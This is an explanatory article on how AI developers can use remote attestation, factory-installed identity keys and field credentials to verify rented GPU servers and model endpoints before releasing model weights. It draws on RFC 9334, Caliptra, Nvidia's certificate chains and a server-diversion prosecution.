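# Establishing trust in AI hardware and model endpoints outside the developer's control

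## What must be proved about a machine that someone else holds

AI developers often run their models on hardware that other companies own. A cloud provider keeps the servers in its own buildings and rents them out, and the developer can reach them only over a network. Remote attestation is the main technical way to check such a machine from a distance. The device signs a report about its identity and software, using a key that nobody should be able to copy out of it, and the remote party checks the report before sending anything of value.

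Suppose a developer rents a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the accelerator chips that run most large models) from a cloud provider in another country. The developer sends the server its model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model permanently. Users then send prompts to a model endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns the model's answers. The provider is the operator. Its staff can open the server's case, and it runs the network that carries every message.

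The arrangement is a recognised use of attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a service that holds a machine-learning model and releases it, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has passed a check. It treats the customer who owns the device as a possible attacker. The document was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, but it is informational and prescribes no protocol.

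Developers have reason to be careful with weights even on their own hardware. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation. That is enough to protect against ordinary intruders but not against espionage by capable states. A developer that rents a server abroad must also guard against the operator's staff and perhaps the operator's government.

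Before the weights leave, the developer needs answers to five questions:

- Which device is this? The developer paid for genuine chips of a certain model, and has to tell them from counterfeits, older parts or a program that imitates a chip. (Identity.)
- What is it running? This covers the firmware, which is the built-in software that starts first, as well as the operating system and security settings such as a debugging mode. (Software.)
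- Who controls it? Somebody has administrator rights, somebody can open the case, and the company on the contract may be neither. (Control.)
- Where is it? The country determines which courts and police can reach the machine, and sometimes whether the chips may lawfully be there. (Location.)
- Is it the machine at the other end of my connection? A true report about a sound server is worthless if the weights then travel to a different one. (Connection.)

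Some of these can easily be true when others are not. A stolen server is still the same device with the same firmware, and a server in the right building, under the right company, may run firmware with a known vulnerability. Control and location can also matter legally in their own right. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the U.S. Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need an export licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

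Users of the endpoint face the same five questions from a worse position, because they have no contract with the operator and see only a network address.

### Signatures, certificates and measured boot

A digital signature scheme uses two linked numbers, a secret private key *sk* and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. Signing a message *m* with the private key produces a signature, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns true or false. Verification fails if even one bit of *m* changes, and nobody should be able to produce a valid signature without *sk*. A successful verification therefore shows that something with access to *sk* signed exactly *m*, but it doesn't show when this happened, who ordered it, or whether another copy of *sk* exists.

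Newsit reports a warning from the U.S. National Security Agency that unpublished findings by AI companies seriously threaten encryption, though American officials described the danger as neither immediate nor general. Common signature schemes, like encryption, depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard, so the warning may also apply to attestation, but it is unclear how far.

A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to, say, a particular GPU from a particular manufacturer. Checking that signature requires the authority's own public key, which a higher authority may have certified. The chain of certificates might run from an individual chip to an authority for that chip model and on to the manufacturer's root key. The checker must already have obtained the root key by some other route. Birkholz and colleagues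 call such a stored key a "trust anchor". They require the store to resist unauthorised additions as well as deletions and changes, since anyone who can add their own root key can make any device look genuine. They also expect the checker to verify the whole chain, including whether an issuer has revoked any certificate in it.

Certificates help with identity. Software is harder, because a compromised program can misreport itself. Measured boot gets round this by making each stage of start-up record the next stage before handing over to it. The record is a hash, a short number computed from the program in such a way that any change to the program gives a different number. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues use, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader (the program that chooses and loads the operating system) and starts it, after which the bootloader hashes the operating system's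 kernel and starts that. No stage may alter the entry about itself, so the earlier stage either signs the entry or puts it into tamper-proof storage. One common form of storage is a register that programs can extend but not overwrite:

R_new = H(R_old ∥ *m*)

H is the hash function, *m* is the new measurement and ∥ joins the two values. Because each new register value is computed from the old one, malicious software that starts late can add entries but cannot reset the register to the value a clean start would have left.

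Measured boot records the firmware and software that a machine loads, but by itself it does not block any of it. Someone has to compare the record with reference values, which are the published measurements of approved firmware and software. The first code to run is held in read-only memory, and nothing measures it. Its correct behaviour is assumed on the manufacturer's word, and a component trusted in this way is usually called a root of trust.

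### The roles, and one challenge

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among several roles. The attester is the device that produces the signed report, which they call "evidence". The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and a policy, and issues a verdict. The relying party acts on that verdict. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign correctly, typically by certifying its key. The manufacturer often supplies the reference values too.

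In the running example, the server is the attester and the developer is the relying party. The chip manufacturer, a third party or the developer itself could run the verifier. One company may fill several roles. If the chip manufacturer certifies the key, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, the developer depends on the same company for all three, so they aren't independent checks. A developer that runs its own verifier still depends on the manufacturer for the key certificate and the reference values.

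The eight GPUs complicate attestation because each can be an attester with its own key. The RFC describes a similar case, a large network router with many slots, where one main slot collects evidence from the others, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the verifier. Layout matters for the GPUs too, because eight valid GPU reports do not by themselves establish that the eight chips are in one server.

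Suppose now that the weights are already on the server in encrypted form, and that the developer is deciding whether to release the decryption key. One exchange, modelled on an example in the RFC, goes like this:

1. The developer asks the verifier for a nonce, a fresh random number *N*. The verifier generates it, notes the time and sends it back.
2. The developer sends *N* to the server.
3. A protected component in the server collects the recorded measurements *M*. It adds *N* and a public key *K* that the server will use for its encrypted connection, and signs all of it: σ = Sign(*sk*, *N* ∥ *M* ∥ *K*).
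4. The server returns *N*, *M*, *K*, σ and its certificate chain. The developer forwards them to the verifier without having to interpret them.
5. The verifier follows the chain to the manufacturer's root key, looks for revoked certificates, tests σ, checks that *N* is the number it issued, and compares *M* with the reference values.
6. The verifier signs a result and sends it to the developer, who applies a policy of its own. If the result passes, the developer encrypts the decryption key with *K*, so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it.

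The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report, such as one recorded before somebody replaced the firmware, because the old report contains the wrong number. Including *K* is one way to meet the RFC's general requirement that evidence stay tied to the environment it describes. Without such a tie, the operator could pass the challenge to another genuine machine and return that machine's answer. The developer still depends on the private half of *K* never leaving the protected environment.

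If the verifier sent the nonce *N* at time t₁ and finished checking the report at t₂, the signature is at most t₂ − t₁ old, but the measurements may be far older. If the exchange takes two seconds on a server that started thirty days ago, the signature is at most two seconds old and the boot record is thirty days old. Birkholz and colleagues therefore add the delay *d* between measuring and signing, and have the verifier require (t₂ − t₁) + *d* < T, where T is the greatest age its policy allows. But *d* comes from the device, so it is only as reliable as the device. The machine's state can also change immediately after it signs, which no nonce prevents.

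Signed timestamps would make the extra message unnecessary, but they need a trustworthy clock. Many trusted execution environments, the processor modes that isolate code and data from a machine's operator, do not contain one.

Contacting the verifier on every visit may be too slow for users of the endpoint. The RFC describes an alternative, the "passport model", in which the device obtains a signed result once and presents it to many relying parties. The device may change after the result is signed, so an older result is weaker evidence of its current state.

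### Who may be hostile

Each of the people who handle the machine, its keys or its traffic can falsify different answers.

| Adversary | Access | What they can falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The hardware, the host software and the local network | Control, location and connection by ordinary means; identity and software by extracting a key or breaking the protected component |
| Courier | The machine between factory and data centre | Control and location, by diverting it; identity, by swapping it where the buyer checks only labels; software, by tampering below the first measured stage |
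| Factory worker | Keys and certificates during manufacture | Identity and software, by copying a private key or obtaining a certificate for a key of their own; connection, by posing as the device |
| Network attacker | Traffic between the parties | Connection, by diverting messages; software, by replaying an old report where the challenge has no nonce |
| Manufacturer | Root keys, firmware signing keys and the chip design | Identity and software, and connection through them; control, if the firmware contains a hidden way in |

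A malicious factory worker gets less attention than a hacker on the network but can do more lasting damage. Birkholz and colleagues point out that if the factory generates keys outside the chip and then copies them in, each key must exist unencrypted somewhere, protected by anything from a secure enclave in silicon to a locked door. Generating the key inside the chip avoids the copying, but an attacker could still substitute a different public key on its way to the certificate authority. The attacker's key would then carry the manufacturer's own certificate.

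Protection against the operator depends heavily on how well the chip resists someone with tools and time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, notes that the threat models of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. The standard itself assumes state operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for accelerators that can attest to their identity and configuration before anyone sends them sensitive data, but it also puts them in guarded rooms where two cleared people must be present at all times. A developer that rents a server abroad gets the attestation at best, and has to rely on whatever guards the operator provides.

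No check described so far protects against the manufacturer, because every chain of trust ends at the manufacturer's root key. Outsiders can also do little to audit the manufacturer. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how the confidential-computing system in Nvidia's GPUs works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, because the system is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A developer's confidence in the root of trust therefore depends mostly on Nvidia's reputation and on what the company stands to lose, although the difficulty of inspecting the system is not evidence of bad faith.

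### Genuine servers, wrong country

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting AI servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user, while a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors in the warehouses where the real machines were supposed to be, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at its August 2025 audit, EconoTimes reports.

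One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the third defendant remains at large, so the account is still an allegation against those two.

If the inspectors had used attestation instead of stickers, the hair dryer would not have helped. Nvidia builds a unique key pair into every H100, one of the restricted chips that the indictment names, and a replica has no such key, so it could not have answered a challenge. But a challenge sent over the network could have reached a real server in China. Its GPUs could have returned a valid signature over a fresh nonce, with a certificate chain ending at Nvidia's root key and measurements that matched approved firmware. That response would have verified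 the GPUs' identity and software, but not who had the machine or which country it was in. An inspector standing beside a replica in the warehouse could not have told from the signature alone that the answer came from somewhere else.

Birkholz and colleagues make a related point about office laptops. A company that checks devices before admitting them to its network wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. They propose accepting only listed devices, either by storing each device's own key or by having the owner certify them. This helps the developer with the rented server because it rules out every other genuine server. It would have done little for the inspectors, since the servers that went to China were the ones listed on the purchase orders.

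## Identity keys created at the factory

A verifier recognises a particular server by relying on a private key that has been inside it since manufacture. The matching certificate, often called an IDevID (initial device identifier) after a term in an IEEE standard for device identity, links the server's public key to a unique serial number. A signature made with the private key identifies the server only if nobody copied the key before delivery, and how the factory created the key determines who could have copied it.

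### Ways to put a key into a chip

Richardson (2025), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, describes three basic methods and two variants that use a separate security chip. This draft for the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the IETF, doesn't rank the methods because too many other factors, mostly human ones, affect how secure each is.

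In the first method, the device generates its own key pair in a protected part of the chip. It sends the public key to the manufacturer's certificate authority in a certificate signing request, and the authority returns a certificate. The private key never leaves the device, so a thief would have to break into the chip or predict the random numbers used to generate it. Prediction is a danger because a new chip may not have a random number generator that anyone can verify. The assembly line may also have to wait for the authority to return the certificate, which slows production.

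Once a device has a key, it must permanently block the installation of another, for example by blowing a fuse. Otherwise a thief could reset it to its unconfigured state and install an identity from a different authority. The device would no longer pass as the original manufacturer's product, but Richardson points out that the new identity could also replace the authority to transfer ownership, which would make expensive equipment more attractive to thieves.

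The second method is to generate the key pair on a factory computer and write it into the device. The random numbers can be better, and the factory can obtain certificates in advance and load the key, certificate and firmware in one step. But anyone with access to the factory's computers, whether an employee or an intruder, could copy the private key. Deleting each key as soon as the device has it leaves much less time for copying, but the production line then has to wait for the certificate authority again. Encrypting the key on its way into the device is difficult because the device doesn't yet have a key to decrypt it with, so factories may have to rely on a direct cable or a private wired network instead.

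A third method involves two companies. The chip supplier puts a random secret, typically at least 256 bits long, into each chip and gives the device manufacturer a copy. Both the chip and the manufacturer then run the same calculation:

(*sk*, *pk*) = KeyGen(PRNG(*seed*))

PRNG is a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. The chip therefore generates the same key pair as the manufacturer, who signs a certificate for *pk* and destroys *sk* and the seed. The manufacturer can do this in a secure room in another country, and the assembly plant never handles a private key. But the chip supplier and the manufacturer could each keep a copy of the seeds, and so could anyone who intercepted them in transit. The seeds often travel in batches by physical courier, and Richardson considers this transfer the least secure step.

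A manufacturer can also add a secure element, a small chip designed so that nobody can read private keys out of it. If the element generates its key in the manufacturer's plant, there should be no copy to steal. If the manufacturer buys elements that already contain keys, it has to trust the supplier's factory, and often a certificate authority that the supplier runs. A thief who steals these elements in transit can sign as if they were the manufacturer's devices, without copying a key. Suppliers can require an activation password, but the device's firmware has to contain that password, probably unencrypted.

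The developer renting the server can't normally tell from a certificate which method produced the key. Richardson suggests questions that a manufacturer could answer publicly, such as how it stores its root key and how many people take part in the first stage of initialising a device. The number of people would be zero in a fully automated factory and a multiple of three in one with three eight-hour shifts. People can be bribed, but an attack on an automated line may be harder to notice.

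### Deriving keys in Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators for data centres. Because the design is public, an outsider can follow the whole path from a secret in the chip to a signed certificate. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, uses DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from an industry body, the Trusted Computing Group. A DICE device calculates its private keys when it starts, from a device secret and measurements of its firmware, so it doesn't have to store them permanently.

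The device secret, which the specification calls the unique device secret (UDS), begins as a random seed in the chip's fuses. The chip can generate the seed itself, an outside machine can supply it, or the factory can combine random numbers from both. The specification gives the length as 384 bits in one passage and 512 in another. The fuses hold the seed only in scrambled form. At each cold start (a start from a full reset), the hardware unscrambles it with a key built into the chip and puts the result, *U*, in a store that software cannot read. It then clears the registers the values passed through. Someone who read the fuses would still need the built-in key to find *U*.

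Code in read-only memory calculates the factory identity key in two steps:

C₀ = KDF(*U*, "idevid_cdi")

(*sk*_I, *pk*_I) = KeyGen(KDF(C₀, "idevid_ecc_key"))

KDF is a key derivation function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, but the output doesn't reveal the inputs. The words in quotation marks are fixed labels that keep keys for different purposes separate. The code erases *U* as soon as it has C₀. Neither formula includes a firmware measurement, so the device has the same identity key for life. In a separate specification for the read-only code, CHIPS Alliance derives a second key from C₀ for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

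The factory now needs a certificate for *pk*_I:

1. Equipment on the production line asks the chip for a signing request through a test port.
2. The read-only code puts *pk*_I in the request and signs it with *sk*_I. The signature shows that whoever made the request has the private key.
3. The code adds an authentication code, calculated from the request and a secret belonging to the chip's vendor.
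4. The equipment passes the request to the vendor's certificate authority, whose signing key is in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for using keys.
5. The authority signs the IDevID certificate.

Step 3 guards against an attacker substituting keys at the factory. The signature from step 2 would not reveal the substitution, because the attacker could sign with the substituted key. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 did not fully prevent such substitution. Version 2.0 protects the request with an authentication code, but an attacker who obtained the vendor's secret could presumably forge that code too.

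The remaining keys depend on what the device runs. The read-only code first mixes in *E*, a random value that the owner may program after delivery, to produce the basis of a field credential. It then adds the measurements:

C₁ = KDF(C₀, *E*)

C₂ = KDF(C₁, *R*)

C₃ = KDF(C₂, H(runtime firmware))

*R* is the value of a measurement register that covers the hash of the first-stage firmware, the debug setting, the security version number and the keys that the manufacturer and owner use to sign firmware. The device generates a signing key pair from each of C₁, C₂ and C₃, and each private key signs the certificate for the next public key. The read-only code erases the identity key after it signs once during start-up, and erases the C₁ key after using it to sign the first-stage firmware's certificate. Firmware that starts later can't recover either key.

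If the manufacturer changes one byte of the first-stage firmware and signs the new version, the firmware's hash will be completely different, and so will *R*, C₂ and C₃. A one-byte change in the runtime firmware changes C₃ but not *R* or C₂, because that firmware is used only in computing C₃.

| Signing key | Depends on | After a change to first-stage firmware | After a change to runtime firmware |
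|---|---|---|---|
| Factory identity key | Device secret | Same | Same |
| Field credential | Also the owner's random value | Same | Same |
| First-stage firmware key | Also *R* | New | Same |
| Runtime firmware key | Also the runtime firmware's hash | New | New |

The new firmware cannot access the old firmware's private key, so it cannot sign a report under the old firmware's certificate. But the new key also has a valid certificate chain that ends at the manufacturer's root, so a verifier that checked only the signatures would accept both versions. To tell them apart, the verifier has to compare the measurements in the certificates with reference values.

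An attacker who changed the same byte but could not sign the changed firmware would normally get no key. The read-only code checks the signatures on the firmware's header, which is linked to every part of the image through a table of hashes. A mismatch stops the firmware from loading.

This protection depends on the read-only code being correct, and auditors found that an early version was not. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reported 26 findings after 30 person-days of work for Microsoft, two of them high-risk and none critical. One of the high-risk flaws could have let another part of the chip present a clean firmware image for checking and then have Caliptra load a malicious one. The malicious firmware might then have received the clean firmware's keys. Caliptra's developers had fixed both high-risk flaws by mid-October 2023. Flaws in the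 read-only code have to be fixed before a chip is made, because the code cannot be patched afterwards.

A developer also can't learn much about a particular factory from an open design. CHIPS Alliance considers secrecy during manufacturing critical but leaves it outside the specification. If an outside machine supplied the seed, the developer can't tell from the design whether that machine kept a copy.

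### Nvidia's certificate chains

Nvidia uses several certificate hierarchies, and its networking documentation describes two of them in some detail. One is for BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors that data centres install in servers. The other is for a switch tray, the unit that links GPUs in Nvidia's rack-sized systems. The switch tray keeps its key in a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a standardised security chip.

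Nvidia (2026) lists the levels of the switch tray's certificate chain, which starts with the Nvidia Identity Root CA. Nvidia's security service manages the root key. The root certifies an intermediate authority for TPM identities, whose key is kept at Nvidia's headquarters. That authority certifies authorities for the facilities that provision devices, with several for each manufacturing facility. A provisioning authority then certifies the TPM's Initial Attestation Key. The private half of this key is inside the TPM and signs the attestation reports.

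The TPM has another identity, an endorsement key certified by the TPM's manufacturer rather than by Nvidia. This key can only decrypt. A verifier can encrypt a random value with the public half and check whether the TPM returns the value, since only the TPM with the private half can decrypt it. A factory can use this test to check that it is certifying a key in a real TPM, although it then depends on the TPM manufacturer as well as on Nvidia. According to Richardson, TPM manufacturers create endorsement keys by the shared-seed method.

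BlueField-3 is closer to Caliptra. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes six certificates. The first three are not specific to one card, so they are stored in the card's software image. The factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory during production. Each time the card starts, it creates the fifth and sixth and keeps them in temporary memory. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the runtime firmware. The card signs its measurements with the sixth certificate's private key.

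The BlueField-3 card follows an early draft of the DICE certificate format, so it stores the firmware hashes under an identifier that the official registry reserves for a different kind of field. A developer writing its own verifier would have to allow for this, because a strict verifier might reject a genuine card.

The GPU's chain has a similar structure. Gu and colleagues count five certificates, two supplied by the GPU and three by Nvidia's driver.

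| Position | Switch tray with TPM | BlueField-3 | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia Identity Root CA | Level 1 | Root certificate |
| Product | TPM identity authority | Level 2 | Model certificate |
| Facility | Provisioning authority | Level 3 | Provisioner certificate |
| Device | Initial Attestation Key | Level 4, written in production | Device Identity Certificate |
| Firmware | No separate certificate | Levels 5 and 6, made at start-up | Attestation Certificate |

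(Nvidia's text doesn't spell out what BlueField-3's second and third levels represent, so their positions in the table are an inference from the other two chains.)

The layers limit the damage from a theft. A thief with one device's key can imitate that device, while a thief with a provisioning authority's key can create certificates for any number of devices that never existed. The root key would allow the same for every product below it. Manufacturers therefore often keep the root key offline, where a signature may take days or weeks to arrange, and leave daily signing to lower authorities.

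A manufacturer must also avoid losing the root key. It can split the key into *n* pieces so that any *k* can reconstruct it. With *n* = 5 and *k* = 3, the company can lose two pieces, and an attacker would need three. The people who keep the root key for the internet's domain name system store their pieces on smartcards in a vault. Richardson notes that they once had to drill the vault open because it wouldn't unlock.

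The developer has to obtain Nvidia's root certificate separately. Nvidia offers certificates for download on a public site. For one family of switch trays, Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists SHA-256 fingerprints, short hashes that a customer can use to check a downloaded file. Someone who had taken over the site could change both the certificate and any fingerprint posted there, so a careful developer would get the fingerprint elsewhere, such as directly from its Nvidia sales contact.

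### The key in the GPU's fuses

Nvidia has published less about where the GPUs' own keys come from. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, writes that each H100 has a unique 384-bit elliptic-curve private identity key burned into its fuses. Nvidia keeps the public key and, according to Nertney, destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing.

That statement suggests that copies of the key existed outside the chip for a time, which would happen if a factory computer generated the key or shared a seed with the chip. The paper doesn't explain who generated the key, where the copies were or how anyone confirmed their destruction. Nvidia may well have handled the process carefully, but the developer has to trust the company on this.

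An attacker with a surviving copy of a GPU's identity key could forge attestation reports. The GPU signs these reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives again at each full reset. Gu and colleagues found that this derivation combines the fused secret with firmware measurements, much as Caliptra's does. But the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, so the attacker could create their own attestation key, certify it, and sign a report with any measurements they liked. That key would have a valid certificate chain to Nvidia's root, even though no GPU was involved.

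### Documented failures

Weak random numbers have exposed keys that devices generated for themselves. Richardson cites a case in which researchers recovered RSA private keys from certified smart cards. RSA is an older signature and encryption scheme whose public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. If two cards generate the same prime, anyone can find it by computing the greatest common divisor of their products. For instance, if the products are 10,403 and 10,807, their greatest common divisor is 101, and dividing by 101 gives the other primes, 103 and 107. The calculation is fast even when the primes have hundreds of digits.

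The elliptic-curve keys in Caliptra and the H100 have no primes to share, but a predictable seed would still expose them, because an attacker who guessed the seed could repeat the key generation. If a faulty generator could produce only 2³² different seeds, an ordinary computer could easily try all of them (about 4.3 billion). Kisliakov and colleagues found a software routine in Caliptra that could return non-random values. They rated the issue as informational, and the developers fixed it.

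Manufacturers have also lost control of keys that they hold themselves. Richardson cites leaked source code from the computer maker MSI that contained Intel keys for equipment manufacturers. Unlike the theft of one device's identity, the leak of a single manufacturer key may affect many products. If the leaked key authorises firmware updates, the manufacturer can't safely use an ordinary update to replace it, and may have to recall every device or replace the hardware.

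A certificate authority can fail without losing its private key if someone persuades it to sign a certificate it shouldn't. Richardson cites the forged website certificates that Comodo issued in 2011. Such an authority can continue operating after it deals with the false certificates, because its key is still secret. In a chip factory, the equivalent would be a substituted signing request, which Caliptra 2.0 tries to prevent.

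Richardson doesn't say how many devices the smart-card or MSI failures affected, and neither case involved AI accelerators. The two cases show that certifying a product didn't guarantee sound keys and that leaks happen at established companies, but they are weak evidence about how often a modern GPU factory makes such mistakes.

### Expiry, revocation and tracking

Caliptra's IDevID certificate expires in the last second of the year 9999, so in effect it never expires. A device may spend years in a warehouse before anyone switches it on, and a certificate that expired in the meantime would leave working hardware without an identity. The manufacturer could perhaps issue a new certificate for the same key, but that wouldn't help if the key were stolen, because the key is derived from a device secret fixed in the fuses. CHIPS Alliance calls the identity non-renewable for this reason, and tries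 to reduce how often owners have to depend on it.

No expiry date limits the damage from a stolen key, so the main remedy is revocation. The manufacturer publishes a signed list of revoked certificates or runs an online service where verifiers can check a particular certificate. Nertney writes that Nvidia's verification service rejects an H100's report if any certificate in the chain has been revoked. The service also checks the certificates behind its reference values, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes fields for their expiry date, online status and reason for revocation.

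Revocation works only after someone discovers the theft. A factory worker who copied a key and used it sparingly might never be noticed. Even after revocation, verifiers will still accept the key if they don't check for revocation or they check an old list. Nertney warns that verifiers cut off from the internet may have stale revocation data.

Revoking a GPU's certificate also harms the honest owner, because the genuine chip has the same key as the imitation and would fail verification too. If the thief took a provisioning authority's key, the manufacturer would have to revoke that authority, and every genuine device it had certified would fail verification. A manufacturer can reduce the number of devices affected by replacing its provisioning authorities often. Richardson's list of questions for evaluating a manufacturer includes how many identities each authority signs before it is replaced.

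The system also needs the manufacturer to keep signing revocation lists as long as the devices are in use. If the manufacturer loses the signing key, the last list eventually expires, and verifiers that require a current list will then reject every device. An attacker who steals the key can also make verifiers reject good devices by revoking their identities.

A permanent identity also makes a device easy to track. Every H100 has an identifier that Nvidia uses to look up the chip's certificate, and anyone who receives the certificate can recognise the chip later. Two customers who rented the same GPU in different months could find out by comparing records. If the operator passed full attestation reports to users of the endpoint, those users could count the GPUs behind it and notice when one moved to another service.

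Some phone makers avoid tracking by loading the same key pair into a large batch of phones, so that a signature identifies the model but not the individual phone. However, an attacker who extracts the key from one phone can impersonate any phone in the batch, and revoking the key ends trust in every phone that shares it. For the rented server, a shared key would also prevent the developer from accepting only the eight GPUs it had listed, since any other GPU in the batch could produce a signature that passes the same check.

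## Credentials issued after delivery, and how they compare

Nobody can replace a factory identity key after a thief copies it, and every customer who rents the chip sees the same key. An owner can reduce both problems with a field credential, which is a key or certificate that a device receives after it leaves the factory. One kind is the LDevID (local device identifier) in the IEEE standard for device identity.

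The owner can sign a new certificate for the device's existing key, or have the device create a new key and certify that. A new certificate for the existing key lets verifiers rely on the owner's certificate authority instead of the manufacturer's, but anyone who copied the private key can still use it. The name "LDevID" doesn't show which method the owner chose, since OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, a specification for industrial equipment, allows an LDevID certificate to use the same key pair as the factory certificate. A developer whose cloud provider advertises LDevIDs should therefore ask whether the keys are new.

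### Field entropy in Caliptra

Caliptra creates a new key pair for the LDevID from C₁, which it computes from C₀ and the owner's random bits, *E*. CHIPS Alliance calls *E* "field entropy" and gives it two 16-byte slots, each of which the owner can write only once. A thief who copied the device secret at the factory can compute C₀ and the factory identity key, but needs *E* to compute C₁. If the owner fills one slot with random bytes, the thief has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values to try, which is far too many to search.

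This works only if the bytes are unpredictable. If an owner wrote each server's asset number into the slot, an attacker would have very few values to try. Filling only part of the slot could also be a mistake. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* divides the same 32 bytes into four 8-byte partitions, and filling just one would leave 2⁶⁴ possibilities. In its threat model for Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance assumes that an algorithm with less than 128 bits of security gives no protection.

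Enrolling a new server would go roughly like this:

1. The owner tells the chip to write random bytes into an empty slot, and resets it.
2. The chip computes C₁ and a new key pair. It signs a certificate for the new public key with its factory identity key.
3. The owner follows the certificate chain from the new key to the factory key and on to the manufacturer's root.
4. The owner looks for other evidence that the new key belongs to this chip. A technician might read it over a cable, for example.
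5. The owner records the new key and from then on accepts only reports whose certificates lead back to it.

Step 4 is necessary because CHIPS Alliance assumes that the thief already has the device secret. Such a thief can use the factory key to sign a certificate for a false LDevID. If the owner relied on that signature alone, the thief could substitute the false LDevID during enrolment. After step 5, the owner should also stop accepting the factory key's signature on any other LDevID, unless the device enrols again.

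Owners don't have to program field entropy. If they leave the slots empty, the chip uses the blank value in the calculation, and the LDevID is exactly as secure as the factory key. If they use the slots, they can renew the key at most twice, by filling one at a time. CHIPS Alliance doesn't generally expect a second-hand buyer to find even one slot free.

LDevID certificates, like the factory certificate, effectively never expire, and Caliptra has no online service for revoking them. An owner can keep a list of accepted certificates and delete an entry when necessary. The alternative is to revoke an authority higher in the chain, which would affect every other device below it.

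The new certificate does little for privacy either. It identifies its issuer by a hash of the factory public key and also contains the chip's permanent identifier, so the chip is as easy to track as before.

### Credential activation in a TPM

A TPM, the standardised security chip, can create new keys whenever its owner wants, but it is difficult to prove to a certificate authority that a new key is in the TPM. Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation* describes the problem on Windows, where someone with local administrator rights could easily pass off a software key store as a TPM. A company's certificate authority also had no way to limit its certificates to particular TPMs.

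Credential activation solves this with the endorsement key, the TPM's built-in decryption key. The verifier starts with the public endorsement key, *EK*, and the public part of the new attestation key, *AK*. It computes the new key's "name", a hash of the public key and the rules for its use. It then chooses a random seed *r* and a random secret *s*, and sends two encrypted values:

Enc_EK(*r*) and Enc_k(*s*), where k = KDF(*r*, Name(*AK*))

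The TPM decrypts *r* with its private endorsement key. It then computes the name of the attestation key it has loaded, uses that name to compute *k*, and decrypts *s*. If the server's software had sent the verifier a public key from outside the TPM, the names would differ, the TPM would compute the wrong *k*, and it could not return *s*.

A correct answer shows that both keys are in the same TPM. As Google's *Credential Activation* explains, the answer also confirms the new key's properties, for instance that nobody can export the private half and that the key signs only attestations. The authority can then issue a certificate for *AK*. The exchange takes four messages: a request, a challenge, an answer and a certificate.

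The answer doesn't show which firmware the TPM is running, although a firmware flaw could undermine every key inside. Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes an alternative that requires no more messages. The verifier encrypts a temporary signing key to the endorsement key. The TPM imports the temporary key and uses it to sign a statement covering both the new attestation key and the TPM's firmware version. The authority can then refuse a certificate to a TPM whose firmware has a known flaw.

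Neither exchange shows which machine the TPM is in. The Trusted Computing Group uses a separate platform certificate for that. A developer who enrolled a TPM over the network could be sure it was genuine, but not that it was attached to the server with the eight GPUs.

The device can also hide which TPM it has. It sends its own endorsement certificate along with, say, nine from other genuine TPMs, and the verifier encrypts the same challenge to all ten. A correct answer then shows only that one of the ten has the new key. The party preparing the challenge doesn't need to see the new public key, since its name is enough, according to Arch Linux's *tpm2_makecredential(1)*. Hiding the TPM's identity may suit an office worker with a laptop, but the developer is paying for one particular server and wants to know which it is.

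### An owner's own certificate authority

Large data centres contain chips from many manufacturers, and each manufacturer has its own root key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has drafted a specification in which the operator signs its own certificate for each device on arrival. The operator's verifiers then need only one root key. If a manufacturer's certificate authority is later compromised, the verifiers can still trust devices already enrolled, because the operator relied on the manufacturer only when signing their certificates.

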